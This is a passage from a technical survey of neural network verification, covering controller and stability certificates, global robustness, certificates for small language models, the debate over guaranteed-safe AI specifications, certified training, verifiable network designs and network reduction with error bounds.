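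When the certificate is a neural network, a verifier has to check the same two conditions for every state in the range: that the certificate accepts only safe states, and that the controller keeps the system among accepted states. Ladner and colleagues include the Cersyve benchmark, which combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one small network. Its input class is the whole bounded state space, which has two to six variables. Three tools answered all 12 questions, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six. The benchmark supplies a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each task, so the even split may mean that the fine-tuned ones passed and the pre-trained ones failed.

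A related property is stability, which means that the system settles at a target state, such as a drone hovering in place. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, much as a ball in a bowl loses height until it comes to rest. If x is the current state and f(x) the next one, the verifier must prove V(f(x)) < V(x). The competition's benchmark does this for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The system has six state variables, and the network has only 275 parameters. Each question covers a ring of states on which V lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs, and no other tool proved any. Even a small network can therefore be difficult for tools that handle the shape of the input class poorly.

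The function f in this benchmark is itself a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to this model rather than directly to the real drone. A proof can extend to the real drone if it leaves enough margin for the model's error. Suppose V falls by at least m per step in the model, the real next state is never more than e away from the predicted one, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then V falls by at least m − L·e per step on the real drone, so it still decreases if e is less than m/L. But the bound e has to hold in every state, and a network verifier can't prove that it does, because the bound depends on how the physical air, motors and batteries behave.

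### Global robustness compares two inputs

Certificates need equations of motion, which image and text classifiers lack. Researchers have therefore looked for global properties that require no knowledge of the right answer. Robustness is the obvious candidate, but a classifier can be robust everywhere only if it gives every input the same label. Suppose no change smaller than ε could alter a classifier's label. A picture of a cat can be faded into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ε. The label would stay the same at each step, so the dog would be labelled "cat". The same argument applies to any two inputs.

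A useful definition therefore has to allow exceptions near decision boundaries, where the label changes. The version of global robustness introduced earlier does this by limiting changes in the scores instead of the label, so that changing the input by at most ε moves no score by more than δ. An input keeps its label if its top score leads by more than 2δ. If the example network labelled inputs "high" when y exceeds 1, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, every input whose y differs from 1 by more than 0.2 would keep its label. The label could change only for the remaining inputs, which make up 15% of the square.

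Other definitions state the exception directly. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires nearby inputs to share a label only when the network is confident about one of them. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the network abstain, and requires two nearby inputs to share a label unless it abstains on either. A network that is never confident, or always abstains, would satisfy these definitions but be useless, so a proof of global robustness means little without a measure of accuracy.

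Checking such a claim involves two copies of the network with linked inputs, and bounding each copy separately ignores that link. In the example, each copy's output lies between 0 and 2, so separate bounds allow a difference of 2. A better method bounds the differences between the copies directly. If each input moves by at most 0.1, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each move by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the two outputs differ by at most 0.4. This bound is twice the true value, but a fifth of the one from separate bounds. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* applies this idea with tighter shapes than intervals.

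Urban distinguishes safety properties, which concern a single run, from hypersafety properties, which compare several runs. Until recently the competition's file format could directly express only safety properties, but Ladner and colleagues report that a new version allows several copies of a network in one specification. Early results are mixed. One new benchmark contains 50 claims that the collision-avoidance networks are monotonic, meaning that an output should move in only one direction as some input rises. Four tools refuted all 50. The networks seem not to have the property, in which case a better verifier would not help. On networks that help run databases and video streaming, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 claims, some of which concerned monotonicity.

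Fairness can take the same form. Tumlin and colleagues check whether changing only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, could change a decision about credit, for example. They also check whether similar applicants get similar outcomes. They report the share of tested inputs around which the tool can prove fairness, so the result is still a collection of local proofs, even though the property compares two people.

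### Text and the embedding gap

With text, it is hard even to define a small change. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can receive about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model, without looking inside it, may have to try every text in the class of inputs being checked. It recommends classes defined by a rule, such as a regular language, which is a set of texts that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. An example is the set of all questions that begin "Are you a" and end with a word from a fixed list. Such a rule can cover a huge number of texts, and a verifier can analyse it together with the model. However, for idealised transformers and texts of any length, there are some questions that no algorithm can always answer.

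Most research instead works with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which language models first turn each token or a whole sentence. Verifiers can put a box around these numbers as they would around pixels, but the box does not match the set of sentences one cares about. This problem is known as the embedding gap.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and two ways of asking the same question were at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them would be a square with sides of length 1. A sentence with the opposite meaning could lie inside it, at (0.9, 0.2), while a third way of asking the question could lie outside, at (1.1, 1). Most points in the square would match no sentence.

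The competition's safeNLP benchmark works this way in 30 dimensions. A small classifier has to recognise either questions about whether a chatbot is human or certain medical queries. For each sentence, the designers created variants by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then drew the smallest box around all the embeddings. The benchmark contains 1,080 boxes, and the best tools proved 418 claims and refuted 662.

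A refutation means that some point in the box gets the wrong label, but that point may not correspond to any sentence, so the classifier might still be right about every real text in the box. A proof covers every variant the designers listed, but they could have checked those by running the classifier on each. It adds a guarantee only for unlisted sentences that land in the box, and nobody knows how many of the likely ones do. The boxes are also mostly empty space. Twenty variants of a sentence span at most 19 dimensions of the 30-dimensional space, so the smallest convex shape that contains them all has no volume.

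That shape, the convex hull, gives a tighter input class. Ladner and Althoff build one hull per word from the embeddings of its synonyms, and allow any combination of one point from each hull. This covers every combination of listed synonyms without running them one by one. The input class still includes points that match no word, and it leaves out paraphrases that change the number or order of the words.

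Their experiments also raise a doubt about requiring that synonyms never change the output. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases, so this property is false for many sentences. Some of these changes may be right, because "interested" is usually followed by "in" and "keen" by "on", and a model that ignored the difference would write bad English. A fixed limit on how fast the output may change with the embedding has a similar drawback. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token, which many tasks require. For example, the word "not" should often reverse an answer.

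### Certificates for language models

The largest language models with published certificates of this kind are tiny by current standards. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* studies GPT-2 in two sizes, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. It lets every embedding value of a short text change by up to a small radius. It then tests whether an attention head (one of several attention calculations run in parallel in each layer) keeps giving its largest weight to the same token, or whether the model keeps predicting the same next token. The last column below gives the share of cases in which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on the share that anyone could certify.

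| What stays the same | Model size | Radius | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token for attention, layer 1 | 124 million | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Top token for attention, layer 2 | 124 million | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Top token for attention, layer 2 | 355 million | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| Next token, against 20 leading candidates | 124 million | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |
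| Next token, against the whole vocabulary | 124 million | 0.002 | 40% | not reported |

The method nearly reaches the limit in the first layer but falls well short in the second, and the larger model takes about 45 minutes per sample. The next-token results cover 50 samples and are not fully proven, because the method carries bounds through many layers by approximating the model with a linear function and estimating the error from sampled points. It doubles this estimate for safety, and attacks on 450 cases found no mistake, but the error between sampled points could still exceed the doubled estimate. The first-layer attention results do not depend on this estimate.

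A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a box of that size contains no real text except the original. The certificate shows that the model tolerates small numerical disturbances, which could matter if someone can tamper with the embeddings directly, but it does not cover even one typo or changed word.

Checking a small box can still reveal something about how the model works. Earlier research found two heads in GPT-2's first layer that both seemed to detect repeated names. At a radius of 0.0005, one head kept its top attention token in all 60 test sentences, while the other did so in only one sentence. Looking at the original sentences alone would not show this difference. The method can also replace the box with a set built around five paraphrases, which can be up to 3,500 times as wide. On BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model, this certified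 the top attention token in 43 to 57% of cases for one head and 0 to 57% for another.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies recurrent models, which read one token at a time and update a memory. It changes the embedding of one token and measures the largest change, or radius, that it can certify as harmless as that token gets further back in the text. For two older designs, GRU and LSTM, intervals became almost useless once the token was 128 steps back. Zonotopes did better, but at 1,024 steps they kept a tenth of the original radius on 24% of the LSTM documents and none of the GRU ones. Intervals did not collapse in this way on Mamba, a newer design. Mamba updates each memory value separately by multiplying it by a non-negative number, and intervals can track that operation without adding error. The distance over which a guarantee remains useful can therefore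 depend as much on the architecture as on the verifier.

Another option is to restrict the prompts instead of using boxes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves claims over declared sets of prompts and a limited choice of next tokens. At GPT-2 scale, it verifies one behaviour, closing quotation marks correctly, in a specially constructed version of the model rather than the original. It also reports a counterexample just outside the declared set. A new set of prompts needs new certificates.

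Ladner and Althoff suggest extending their layer-by-layer proofs for GPT-2 by verifying each block of layers on its own box of inputs, then showing that the block's outputs always fit inside the next block's box. If this held for every block, the separate proofs would combine into one about the whole model. So far the boxes are too small. At layer 6, for example, they would need to be about five times as wide.

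### The dispute over specifications

Even a perfect verifier for language models would need a property to prove. People worry that AI systems could manipulate their users or help someone build a weapon, but these harms are hard to express as conditions on output numbers. Researchers disagree about whether this difficulty is permanent.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are the best-known optimists. They propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. They favour proof partly because testing covers only the situations testers think of, and a capable system may behave differently once people rely on it. A proof's assumptions are at least written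 down, so other people can challenge them. Other safety-critical industries already have to give quantitative arguments of this kind for their designs.

The controller certificates are a small working example, in which the equations of motion are the world model and "never hit the wall" is the specification. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims to extend the approach to larger systems such as power grids.

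Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the opposing case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof about symbols applies to the world only if the symbols describe the world accurately, and Dickson argues that they will not for the most serious threats. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biology can offer, and precise measurements of the people who might be exposed to it. A better verifier would not provide that model or those measurements. Harm from text is at least as hard to define, since the same paragraph about chemistry can help both a student and a poisoner.

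Supporters have a good answer to part of this, which is that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. It can give a range of possible outcomes instead of one prediction, as the bound e did for the drone. A proof that holds for the whole range also holds for the actual outcome, provided that outcome is within the range. The system can switch to a simple, safe backup when it observes something outside the range. The specification can be cautious too. For example, a grid controller doesn't need a definition of harm if the rules forbid it to overload any line.

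But too much caution can make a guarantee impossible. The drone's guarantee no longer holds once e reaches m/L. Similarly, a model of society broad enough to include everything that might follow from a paragraph of text would include disasters, so no useful paragraph could pass. Switching to a backup helps only if the damage is visible in time and the backup is safe, and these conditions may not hold when a recipe for a pathogen leaks.

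On present evidence, the critics have the stronger case about general-purpose AI. The proofs that cover a whole state space involve a handful of variables and rules that an engineer can write in one line. The optimists' approach looks more promising for systems with a restricted job, where the surroundings are simple enough to model and the AI can act only through a few controls. AI may speed up the work, since Vibecheck shows it can already write a competitive verifier. It could probably help write world models too, but someone would still have to check those models against the world.

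## Training and designing networks that are easy to verify

The methods described so far take the trained network as given. Developers who know in advance that they will want a proof can make one easier to find. They can change the training so that bounds on the finished network are tight, or build the network from parts that guarantee a property whatever the weights are.

### Training on a bound

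Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss depends on the margins, which are the gaps between the correct label's score and each of the other scores. If the margins on an image are m1, m2 and so on, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−m1) + exp(−m2) + …).

The ordinary loss is close to zero when every margin is large and positive. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound that holds over a whole box around the image. Computing these bounds with interval arithmetic gives the interval-bound loss, L_IBP. Suppose the margins on an image are 4 and 3, so the ordinary loss is 0.07. If their lower bounds over the box are only −1 and 0.5, L_IBP is 1.46, so training keeps changing the weights. Once all the bounds are positive, one pass of interval arithmetic proves that the network assigns the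 same label everywhere in the box.

This loss tends to make neurons stable. In a linear layer, the width of a neuron's range is the sum of the incoming widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking weights, and narrower ranges are less likely to contain zero. Training can also switch a neuron off over the whole box, so that it outputs exactly zero and adds no width. A verifier never has to split a stable neuron, so proofs get shorter. But small weights and many switched-off neurons also reduce accuracy, because the network can't capture as much detail.

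Although linear bounds are tighter than intervals, using them in training usually gives worse networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes this to optimisation, because tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, so gradient steps work less well.

### Adding real attacks to the loss

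Adversarial training instead uses gradient search to find a bad input in the box and trains on that input. The resulting networks resist attacks well but are very hard to verify. Melis and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 88.67% of test images correctly, and on 72.41% of test images it withstood a strong set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. But α,β-CROWN couldn't prove the network robust on any of the first ten images within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

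The adversarial loss L_adv is never higher than the true worst-case loss, and L_IBP is never lower. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed mixing the two in a method called MTL-IBP:

L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP, with α between 0 and 1.

An older method, SABR, instead computes interval bounds over a smaller box around the attack. Either loss can fall below the true worst case, so a low value does not prove robustness, and a verifier has to check the network after training. De Palma and colleagues found that mixtures closer to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give better networks.

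A very small weight on the interval loss is enough. Melis and colleagues tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a similar mixture. As they lowered the weight, standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) rose. Certified accuracy (the share classified correctly and proved robust) rose at first, then fell sharply.

Networks trained with mixed losses depend more on a strong verifier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained several published CIFAR-10 networks and checked them with linear bounds alone, without splitting. For a network trained purely on intervals, this certified 53.21% of images at radius 2/255, and attacks showed that no verifier could certify more than 57.50%. For an MTL-IBP network, the figures were 50.09% and 68.76%. Splitting could therefore add far more for the MTL-IBP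 network, and branch and bound had certified 63.24% for its original version.

### What certified training achieves

The 2026 competition included six MTL-IBP networks, each with seven layers. Ladner and colleagues report results for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has larger photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
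|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, widening the network lowered certified accuracy by nearly six points, but the wide network may be more robust than the normal one. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would score 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks took about 830 hours of computation and left the robustness of those images undetermined.

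At 8/255 there are few timeouts, so a better verifier would hardly help. About a fifth of the images are classified correctly but have a genuine counterexample nearby.

Two other 2026 studies improve on some of these figures, though neither beats 66.04% at 2/255. Melis and colleagues trained a network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the original, while also lowering L_IBP. Their method certified 65.08% at 2/255, with a standard accuracy of 79.21%, and 35.84% at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% on TinyImageNet by searching more thoroughly for good training settings.

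Training networks to be easy to verify makes them much less accurate. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get more than 95% of images right. The networks that Melis and colleagues certified scored about 9 points below their teachers at 2/255 and almost 20 points below at 8/255, and training for robustness had already lowered the teachers' accuracy somewhat.

Published scores are probably also a little too high. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images. When they used separate images instead, the results got worse. They also found that progress at larger radii has stalled. In 2018, interval training certified about 32% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. With well-chosen settings, the same basic method now reaches 35.35%, about the same as the newer mixed losses, but with somewhat lower standard accuracy.

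### A safe radius from the Lipschitz constant

Certified training makes a proof likely, but someone still has to run a verifier on each image. Some network designs give a guarantee for every input without that step. One limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much any change in the input can alter the output.

Suppose that changing every input by at most r moves each score by at most K·r, and that the top score leads by m. Since the top score can fall by K·r while a rival rises by K·r, the label cannot change as long as

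r < m/(2K).

Running the network once gives the lead m, which determines a certified radius. With K = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 requires a lead of about 0.063. The bound holds over the whole input space, but where the lead is small, the radius may be too small to be useful, and the network can abstain.

A designer can find a valid K by multiplying the limits for each layer. A linear layer multiplies the largest input change by at most the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron, and a ReLU never enlarges a change. In the example network, both linear layers have a limit of 2, so K = 4 is valid. The true constant is 2, so using K = 4 halves the certified radius.

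Part of the slack comes from ReLU. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but writing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives a product of 2. A layer that sorts its inputs can instead sort x and −x and pass on the larger, which is |x|, with a product of 1. According to *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019), Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting layers can approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

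SortNet, a design of this general type, certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255, clearly more than any of the ReLU networks above. But it certified only 56.94% at 2/255, and only 18.18% on TinyImageNet. A strict limit on the Lipschitz constant therefore seems to help mainly when the radius is large and there are few classes.

### Monotone and lattice networks

A network can also be built to be monotone, meaning that its output never falls when chosen inputs rise. Software that estimates how many database records match a query needs this property, because widening a query can't reduce the number of matches. If all the weights are zero or positive and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can't lower the output of any later neuron. This guarantees monotonicity for every pair of inputs without any verification, so a network built this way would have satisfied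 the monotonicity properties that the collision-avoidance networks violated.

Non-negative weights also make interval bounds exact. The largest output over a box of inputs comes from running the network on the box's upper corner, and the smallest from its lower corner. However, a ReLU network with only non-negative weights is convex, so it can't represent a quantity that rises and then levels off. Designers can fix this by using an activation that levels off, such as one that stops rising at 1. Monotonicity also makes little sense for some tasks, such as classifying photographs, where brightening a pixel may be evidence for a cat in one picture and against one in another.

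Two-level lattice networks make the linear pieces explicit. The network computes a list of linear functions, takes the minimum over each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. Any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces can take this form. The example network becomes

y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1),

with one function in each group. These are the four linear pieces from the earlier check of activation patterns, and the same check proves y ≤ 2.5.

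With larger groups, the output exceeds a limit c only if all the functions in some group exceed c at the same point. One linear program per group can rule this out. Proving that the output never falls below c takes more work because all the groups must be considered together. The lines where the linear functions equal c divide the input space into regions, within which every function stays on one side of c. With 64 functions and two inputs there are at most 2,081 regions, but the number grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

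The form therefore doesn't guarantee any particular property, but it lets a verifier prove limits on the output with little computation over an input box with few dimensions. The competition's lattice networks have two inputs and up to 64 functions. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark's proposer generated these networks at random to compare specialised algorithms with general verifiers, so the results don't show how well such networks learn a real task.

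### Output layers that enforce a rule

A projection layer replaces the network's raw output with the nearest point in a permitted set. If a generator's power must lie between 0 and 100 megawatts, the layer turns 107 into 100. If three outputs must add up to 90 and the raw values are 30, 40 and 26, it subtracts 2 from each. For more complicated sets, the layer solves a small optimisation problem on every run. The final output is then in the permitted set on every input, however far outside it the raw output was.

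The rule can also depend on the input. A collision-avoidance system could remove "no action" from the options whenever another aircraft is directly ahead. This would guarantee one of the ten properties discussed earlier without proving anything about the network. But projection only enforces rules that a program can check on a single run, so it can't by itself make a classifier robust. It can also hide a failure, since an output of 100 megawatts is permitted even when the right answer is 20.

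| Design | Guarantee | Inputs covered | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Lipschitz constant | Scores change by at most K times the input change | All | The lead may be too small to protect the label |
| Monotone network | Output never falls when chosen inputs rise | All | The true relationship may not be monotone |
| Two-level lattice | None automatically, but output limits are cheap to prove | A chosen box with few dimensions | The property may be false |
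| Projection layer | Output stays in the permitted set | All | The output may be permitted but wrong |

### Provable networks exist, but they are hard to find

The accuracy lost in certified training may be avoidable. Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region (including its boundary) and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range on every box in the region. In principle, then, an accurate and robust classifier has a close copy that can be verified with interval bounds.

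The copy may need a different arrangement of neurons. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) are two networks for the same function, which equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that. For inputs from 0 to 2, interval arithmetic bounds the first network's output by [−1, 2] and the second's by [0, 1], which is the exact range.

The proof builds its network by cutting the function into thin horizontal slices and assembling each slice from small bumps on a fine grid. The network clips each slice, so interval errors can't build up. This construction is of little practical use for images, because a grid with ten steps per input would have 10^3072 cells for a small colour photograph. Baader and colleagues don't offer a training method and leave the required network size to future work.

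Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a limit on interval arithmetic that seems to contradict the previous result. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The output should be positive within any distance below 1 of the middle point, and negative within any such distance of the other two. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, meets this requirement. But for inputs from −r to r, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it can prove the output is positive only when r is below 1/2.

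A network with steeper steps does better. Let clip(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)), which limits z to values between 0 and 1, and consider

clip(100(x + 1)) + clip(100(1 − x)) − 1.5.

Interval bounds are exactly 0.5 on the middle box of radius 0.99 and −0.5 on the other two. But at x = −0.999 the output is −0.4, which has the wrong sign. Replacing 100 with 1,000 corrects the sign there, but points closer to −1 still get the wrong sign. Mirman and colleagues proved that there is no ReLU network of any size for which the claim can be proved with intervals for every radius below 1.

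The two theorems are compatible because the network can depend on the accuracy required. Each radius below 1 has a suitable network, but no single network works for all of them. As the boxes approach each other, the permitted error shrinks to zero, so any fixed amount of slack in the interval bounds eventually exceeds it.

Networks with one hidden layer have a more serious limitation. Suppose points with alternating labels lie 2 apart, and each needs a guarantee out to radius 0.1. Mirman and colleagues showed that interval analysis can't verify any one-hidden-layer network on 25 or more such points, even though the regions around them are far apart. They cite Wang and colleagues as showing that two hidden layers are enough for the kind of approximation that Baader and colleagues proved possible.

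Wang and colleagues also showed that converting an arbitrary network into a form that interval analysis can verify is NP-hard, because a fast method would let one verify any network quickly by converting it and running interval analysis once. This doesn't prove that training from scratch must fail, since training only has to find some accurate network, not copy a given one.

Mirman and colleagues suggest their results explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem probably doesn't explain much of it, because it requires boxes that come arbitrarily close to each other, and photographs of different things are usually much further apart than 2/255. The size of the network required and the difficulty of finding its weights seem more likely causes. Mixed losses avoid part of the problem by leaving the verifier to prove what interval analysis can't.

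## Shrinking the network with a bound on the error

When a trained network is too large to verify, order reduction can produce a smaller one to study instead, provided there is a bound on the difference between the two. Engineers have long used order reduction on large systems of equations, where an error bound can be derived from the equations.

### Checking an answer against its equations

A simulation of heat flowing through an engine block may have a million unknowns, but the solutions for different operating conditions are often similar. Each may be close to a weighted sum of the same few dozen patterns, called modes. Order reduction computes the modes from some full solutions and then solves only for the weights. If the full system is Ac = f, the columns of V are the modes, and a is the vector of weights, the method approximates c by Va and solves VᵀAVa = Vᵀf. The number of modes is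 the rank of the reduced model.

The reduced answer ĉ = Va usually doesn't satisfy the full equations exactly. The residual ρ = Aĉ − f measures the mismatch, and we can compute it without knowing the true solution c. Since Ac = f, the residual equals A(ĉ − c). So if A multiplies the length of every vector by at least α, the length of the error ĉ − c is at most the length of the residual divided by α.

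If a reduced model returns a = 1.1 and b = 1.9 for the equations 4a + b = 6 and a + 3b = 7, the left-hand sides come to 6.3 and 6.8, so the residual is (0.3, −0.2), which has length 0.361. The coefficient matrix multiplies the length of every vector by at least 2.38, so the error is at most 0.361/2.38, or about 0.152. The true solution is a = 1 and b = 2, so the actual error is 0.141.

*Symbol-Based Residual Certification of Reduced and Neural Surrogates for Tempered-Fractional CGMY Pricing* (Damircheli, 2026) applies the idea to put options, which give their owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. The full model has 1,022 unknowns that change over 240 time steps. Errors can persist from one step to the next, so the bound sums the squared residuals over all steps, weighted by how strongly the equations damp an error. A theorem gives a lower limit on this damping for any choice of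 the model's parameters.

The target was a price error of at most one cent, or 0.00118 in the units of the bound. Damircheli tested 30 queries, each with its own market parameters, using a tight bound and a looser one that takes milliseconds to compute.

| Modes | Median true error | Certified by the tight bound | Certified by the fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00031 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
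| 56 | 0.00006 | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 64 | 0.000017 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| 80 | 0.0000007 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

With 48 modes the median error was already well within the tolerance, but the tight bound was about 12 times the true error, so it certified nothing. The model needed 56 to 64 modes to pass. The extra modes added little computing time. With 80 modes, a certified answer took 9 milliseconds on average over 10,000 queries, compared with 260 milliseconds for solving the full system. Preparing the reduced model took about 25 minutes, so it saves time overall after roughly 6,100 queries.

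If the bound is too large, the program solves the full system, starting from the reduced answer, and checks the result again. This happened for 0.07% of the 10,000 queries. A model combined with a check and a fallback can guarantee the accuracy of every answer it certifies without anyone testing the possible queries in advance. The guarantee covers the error relative to the full system of equations, which itself approximates the pricing model. Comparisons with an independent method on 32 queries put that approximation's error below a quarter of a cent.

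Damircheli also trained neural networks to predict the weights of the modes. Even the best failed, with certified bounds at least 46 times the tolerance and true errors about 12 to 14 times it. The residual includes the change from one time step to the next divided by the length of the step, so a prediction that jitters slightly over time can have a large residual even when each value is fairly accurate. Damircheli doubts that longer training would close the gap, but leaves open whether a better architecture could.

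The same check works on an answer from any source. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, built a checker for simulations of the electric field around a heart-treatment electrode. It reads the answer and a written description of the physics, but not the program that computed the answer. Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct program. The checker caught all five, although in each case the output still converged as the grid became finer, which is the usual test of a simulation. The checker also gave valid error bounds for neural networks that predict the weights of modes. The bounds were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and between 0.3% and 25% wide outside it.

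### Why most networks have no such check

No equation determines what score a photograph should get for "cat". The only reference for a smaller network g is the original network f, so the only way to measure g's error on an input x is to compute f(x) − g(x).

Measuring how badly a set of proposed neuron values fails the layer equations of f, such as h = ReLU(Ax + b), takes as much work at each input as running f, because it means evaluating every layer. In the pricing study, even the check that used all 1,022 unknowns took only 6% as long as a full solve, because solving such a system takes many more operations than testing a solution. Running a feedforward network doesn't involve a slow solve that the check could avoid.

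Running f on one input is already fast. Bounding f(x) − g(x) for every x in the input class is the hard part, and a residual at one input doesn't help. Networks trained to solve a known physical equation are an exception, because we can check each of their answers directly against the equation.

### Measuring the difference with a combined network

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, allow any method of reduction and measure the error afterwards. They place the original network f and the reduced network g side by side, feed both the same input, and add a last layer that computes f(x) − g(x). If g has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. The result is an ordinary network, so a verifier can bound its output over the input class.

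Suppose the verifier shows that the difference is never larger than τ. Then every output of f lies within τ of the output of g on the same input. (Xiang and Shao print half this distance in one proposition, but their own definition requires the whole of it. If f always returns 1 and g always returns 0, the largest difference is 1, and so is the distance between the outputs.)

For the example network, a reasonable reduction is the single neuron g = 2·ReLU(x1). The difference y − g lies between 0 and 1, reaching 1 at the points (0, 1) and (0, −1). Since g is at most 2, this proves y ≤ 3, which is too weak to prove the claim y ≤ 2.5. Adding 0.5 to g would halve the largest absolute difference but raise the maximum of g to 2.5, so the bound would still be 3.

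Xiang and Shao designed the method for controllers. To show that a car with a neural cruise control keeps a safe distance, a verifier has to track the car over many time steps and bound the controller's output at each one. If it computes τ once, over all the inputs the controller could receive, it can use the smaller network at every step and widen the output bounds by τ. Xiang and Shao report that this saved a lot of time on a cruise-control example. However, adding τ at every step can enlarge the computed set of positions and speeds the car might reach until it includes a collision that the real controller would avoid.

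A designer can also choose the smaller network to keep the difference small. Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, calculate its weights by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case difference. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices that becomes slow as the matrices grow. In their first example, a network with one input and ten hidden neurons, the bound held for every reduced size they tried but was well above the true error. In their second example, deleting the 32 smallest of 56 weights left a network that returned 1/2 for every input, while their method kept some of the shape of the original network's output. They left larger networks to future work.

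### Merging neurons that barely change

Some reductions cause no error. If a ReLU neuron is off for the whole input class, deleting it doesn't change the output. If several neurons in a layer are always on, they are linear and can be merged into the next layer. This is why the example network becomes 2·x1 near (0.5, 0). The example network has no such exact reduction on the whole square.

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, extend this to neurons that change a little. They remove every neuron whose output stays inside a narrow range and add its possible contribution to the biases of the next layer. Let B be the removed neurons, with outputs between l_B and u_B, and let K be the neurons that remain. The incoming sums of the next layer become

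W_K·h_K + b + W_B·[l_B, u_B].

The last term is an interval, calculated with interval arithmetic. The bias therefore becomes an interval too, and the verifier has to allow for every value in it. Because the original sum always lies in the new range, a proof about the reduced network also holds for the original network.

Suppose three neurons have outputs in [0.97, 0.99], [0.98, 1.00] and [0.96, 0.98], and their weights into the next neuron are 2, −1 and 0.5. Their combined contribution lies between 1.42 and 1.49. Removing all three and adding 1.455 to the next neuron's bias changes that neuron's input by at most 0.035.

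On the example network, the same rule gives a bound too loose to prove the property. Each neuron ranges over [0, 2], so replacing both with 1 ± 1 gives an output of 2 ± 2, which proves only that y ≤ 4. The reduction is sound and removes both neurons, but it ignores how h1 and h2 depend on each other. Plain intervals gave the same bound earlier for the same reason.

Before analysing a layer, the method runs interval arithmetic one layer ahead, which is fast, to get the neurons' ranges. It uses these ranges to decide which neurons to remove, then builds zonotopes only for the rest. The program first tries a very small network and, if the proof fails, allows more neurons until the proof succeeds or the original network is restored, so the user doesn't have to choose how narrow a range must be for a neuron to be removed.

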